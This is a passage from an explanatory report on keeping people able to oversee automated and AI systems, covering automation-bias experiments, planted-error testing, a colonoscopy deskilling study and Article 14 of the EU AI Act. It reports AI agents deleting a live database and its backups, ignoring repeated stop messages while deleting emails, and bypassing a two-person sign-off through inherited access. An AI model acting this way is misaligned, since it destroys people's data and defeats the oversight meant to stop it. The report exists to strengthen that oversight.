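
One incident can appear in several rows. In 114 of the 152 undetected failures, a person was involved at each step, so involvement alone didn't ensure that anyone noticed. Lack of time was a much more prominent problem when the agent took the lead. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Even an attentive developer could hardly have read and understood the command and stopped the agent in that time, but a permission request would at least have made the agent wait.

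Stopping an agent can fail even when there is time. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut down the process, and it had deleted more than 200 emails by then. An interruption sent as a message works only if the agent obeys it, so a reliable stop control has to work from outside the agent.

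An approval requirement can also fail because the agent gets around it. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

These counts can't show how often each failure happens. Wang and colleagues included only publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong, so a developer who rejected a dangerous command in time wouldn't appear. There is therefore no count of successful interventions to compare with the 42 failed ones. Undetected errors are probably undercounted too, since somebody eventually had to notice an error for it to enter a database.

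### Giving a reason before approving

If people approve commands without thinking, a designer could require some evidence of thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists two ways to do this among many other measures. With *pre-commitment*, people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. With *reasoning probes*, the system shows them a question at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

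For the delete command, the question might be which branches will be deleted and who else uses them. If a developer writes "only the old ones on my laptop", the answer is wrong, because the command specifies the server. A developer who can't answer has good reason not to approve the command yet. Pre-commitment suits plans better. A developer could sketch an approach before seeing the agent's, just as engineers can list hazards before seeing an AI's list.

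Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if AI developers use approvals as a training signal, a tired person who accepts anything that reads smoothly will reward the agent for plans that are easy to skim. Over time, agents could become harder to supervise without anyone intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk and have not measured it.

They expect the objection that better explanations and activity logs would solve the problem without extra work for the user. They agree that better tools are necessary, but say that people seldom study explanations in detail and that a wrong explanation can make people more confident in a wrong decision. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This matters because many Claude Code users have already turned off simpler requests.

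The proposal can therefore work only if the questions are rare. At 20 seconds each, 100 written reasons a day would take over half an hour, and people would soon paste the same sentence each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Like the cost rule, this saves the operator's attention for the most harmful errors. There may be few such points, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service were irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 100 actions a day would have to give a reason less than once a day on average.

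The difficulty is recognising those actions. The agent that erased the database used an access token issued for managing web domains, which nobody expected to allow deletions. A rule based on the token's intended purpose would have let the command through without a question.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures they propose in their position paper. Anthropic's experiment would be easy to extend to test them. One group of testers would approve commands as before, while another would first have to write down what each high-risk command changes. If the second group still approved most of the planted commands, the requirement would only have slowed careless approvals.

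## Keeping people able to handle failures that nobody flagged

Every detector misses some cases that only an attentive person will catch. An operator who has seen most problems flagged in time has less reason to stay attentive, so advance flagging could make people worse at handling the failures it misses.

### Reading silence as safety

One way to test this is to compare people whose aid fails with people who have no aid. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, air traffic controllers did worse with a device that failed than with no device. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

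Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied what makes people assume nothing is wrong when an automated aid raises no alarm. They trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part failed, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could also check the tank levels and gas flows themselves. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could count how often people checked.

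All participants in one experiment learned to find faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly through an hour of training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and did not report the tenth. Of the people who had only been told that the aid might fail, 80% overlooked this fault until the system had reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults.

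With 23 participants, the percentages probably mean eight of ten people in one group and two of eleven in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the true gap could be much smaller. Nobody worked without the aid, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the aid did. It is also unclear how the training helped. The group that had seen misses checked more often while the aid was silent (19 readings a minute, compared with 14), but the people who caught the tenth fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it.

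Some people check an AI system's output without being prompted. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with a language model's help, many participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty still verified its answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Others said they trusted it and saw no need to check. The first group may have learned to check from ordinary experience of chatbots' errors, as the students did from the two missed faults. When the model's uncertainty was shown, people often used it as a cue to check rather than as a measure of how likely the answer was to be wrong, and a confident wrong answer gives them no such cue.

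### Handing the task back for a while

An operator who does a task by hand has to pay attention to it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether briefly doing a task manually improves monitoring afterwards. Participants flew three half-hour sessions in a simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been missing too many of the automation's failures took it over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

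All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for a working day or a month.

Handing the task only to people who need it would let the automation run more of the time, but it is hard to do outside a laboratory. The experimenters had created every failure and could count the ones each participant missed. A hospital doesn't know about errors nobody has noticed, so it can't tell which nurses have stopped checking.

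*What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower an operator's performance, so the operator should get the task back when conditions are easy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* also recommends reducing automation when the workload drops, because too little work can be as harmful as too much. It cites several studies in which automation that adjusts to the situation improved operators' awareness and preserved their skills. To keep a driver in practice, a car should therefore hand over control on a clear, dry motorway, long before any roadworks.

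### Training with a system that visibly fails

The spacecraft experiment suggests that people learn more from seeing a failure than from hearing that one is possible. But seeing one kind of failure teaches them little about other kinds. On the last fault of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair. Having seen the aid miss faults during training made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. The Volvo drivers who had felt the car drift out of its lane, and later drove into a rubbish bag, fit this pattern. Trainers therefore have to demonstrate each kind of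 failure separately.

More checking also does not always prevent errors. About a fifth of the people who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to reject the aid's advice.

The people who had trained with a perfect aid soon caught up with those who had received failure training. When the aid stayed silent for a second time, 22% of the perfect-aid group overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of the other group. They seem to have learned as much from missing a single fault during the test as they would have from the training. Failure training thus matters most where the first failure can kill someone, because people can learn on the job from early mistakes that do little harm.

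The training is less certain to work for a system that rarely fails. The aid missed a fifth of the faults in training and a seventh in the test, which followed in the same session. A driver who saw three staged failures on a training day may have had a year of faultless driving by the time a real one happens. Staging more failures, however, could make operators distrust a good system and waste time on needless checks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes do. In an experiment described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, participants lost trust as an AI's advice got worse, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved.

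### Planted errors

Airport security staff look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. To keep them alert, the machine sometimes inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the image of a harmless bag. The screener then sees a message saying it was a test, and the machine records whether they caught it.

Planted items can make it worthwhile for an operator to do checks that would otherwise be sensible to skip. In the earlier example, a check cost 1 but its expected gain was only 0.5 (a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching a failure worth 500). Suppose that 2% of cases are tests, and that catching one is worth *V* to the operator, perhaps because it counts towards their certification. The expected gain from a check becomes 0.5 + 0.02*V*, which is greater than 1 if *V* is greater than 25, a twentieth of the value of catching a real failure.

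Tests also show who has stopped checking. An operator who handles 200 cases a day would get four tests a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days, which is enough to estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points. The same month would contain about four real failures, and a supervisor would learn only of those that somebody noticed. A manager could use the test results to decide who should get a task back for a while, as the 1996 experiment did with its own failures.

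Testing operators with planted errors suits work that arrives in separate pieces, such as bags, scans or a coding agent's commands, but nobody can safely plant an obstacle in front of a car at 130 km/h. Each test also has to be harmless if the operator misses it, which is why Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw. Tests can include only errors that somebody has thought of, so operators may become good at spotting only those. They may also start to assume that anything alarming is probably a test. Anthropic planted one command per person to measure vigilance, so its study doesn't show whether repeated tests would improve vigilance.

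### Practice without the aid, and the colonoscopy study

An operator who notices a failure still needs the skill to deal with it, and Bainbridge expected that skill to fade without use. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps (growths in the bowel) in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the tool was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and in the three months after.

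They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection dropped by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors seem mainly to have found fewer of the less serious growths.

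#### Other explanations for the drop

The study had no comparison centre that continued without AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which might partly be because their rates were unusually high that autumn.

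Detection was also lower on days with AI than before AI arrived, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. A change in the patients or the workload could explain this, since either would affect days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had made the doctors worse when working alone. The study can't determine which explanation is right, but if theirs is, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors overstate its benefit.

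It also doesn't show that the doctors lost skill. The researchers argue against other changes over time by saying that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months, but that reasoning counts equally against a loss of skill due to AI. A loss of attention is more plausible. The researchers cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

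After the tool arrived, the doctors in the study still did nearly half the colonoscopies without it, so they had plenty of unaided practice. If AI did cause the drop, that practice did not prevent it. Unaided work might still preserve manual skill over many years, but a six-month study can't test that.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said there were several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. Until those trials are done, their result is weak evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill, though it is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how well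 doctors perform unaided.

### What the measures cost

The price of keeping people in practice depends on how much worse they are than the system. These are rough costs, using the experiments' own schedules where they exist:

| Measure | Time or automation lost |
|---|---|
| Handing the task back for 10 minutes in every 90 | 11% of automated time |
| Training with staged failures | About an hour per person, plus the time to build the failures |
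| Four planted errors a day, at half a minute each | Two minutes a day |
| One day in five without the aid | 20% of the aid's benefit |

The first measure is only slightly uncomfortable for a driver on an empty motorway, but days without AI can have much more serious consequences in a hospital. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. With that difference, a clinic that did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients. The number would be smaller if the trials overstate the benefit.

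A simulator avoids this loss because doctors can practise on recorded cases while patients still benefit from AI, but it takes up staff time. Planted errors need the fewest resources for work that comes in separate cases, and they show whether the other measures are needed. But they don't teach anyone how to respond to an error, so they can't replace practice.

### What an operator needs in order to act late

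Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Without that control, they warn, oversight makes people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

As part of that control, the operator needs the authority to stop the system on suspicion, without first finding a manager and without a penalty if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. An operator who has to justify every stop will wait for certainty, and by then the error may have done its damage.

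The stop control also has to work when the system ignores instructions, as the agent in the Meta director's inbox did. For example, the control could cut off the agent's access to the account. Staff need to test it regularly, as they would a fire alarm.

Stopping can be dangerous. A robotaxi that halts in a junction blocks traffic, and a program that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some duplicated and others missing. A designer therefore has to decide what state the system should end up in and provide a fallback that gets it there, as UNECE requires of cars that drive themselves on motorways.

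Reversible actions give the operator more time to correct an error. One coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. If the database had hidden the deleted data and erased it only after 30 days, a developer who noticed the loss the next morning could have restored everything. The developer would have had a month to intervene instead of nine seconds, without needing to be more attentive. The recoverable data has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can delete that too.

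Many actions have effects that can't be reversed, such as a dose of radiation or a collision. Some actions can be delayed, as when an email program holds a message for a minute before sending it. If an action can't be reversed or delayed, a person who notices the error afterwards is too late, and protection has to come from approval beforehand or an automatic safeguard.

Some failures are invisible in any single case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which developers look at results over days or weeks. A radiologist reading one mammogram can't tell that scores have been too low since the clinic bought a new scanner. Someone who compares this month's scores with last month's might notice, but only after some patients have received a wrong score.

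### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these safeguards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

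- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

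The EU delayed these duties for high-risk systems when it amended the Act in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

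The article leaves most design questions open. It doesn't require a system to flag its limits in advance, and it sets no minimum for how much warning people need or how many errors they must catch. It requires a safe stop but doesn't specify how fast the stop must be, what counts as a safe state or how often to test the stop. Some of this vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers both recruitment software and industrial machinery, since no single number would suit both.

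Article 14 requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness is not always enough. Everyone in the spacecraft experiment knew that the aid might fail, but most of those who had never seen it fail still overlooked the first silent fault. The article doesn't explicitly require staged failures, planted errors or unaided practice. A provider could put a warning in the manual and argue that it had done enough, without measuring whether operators catch errors.
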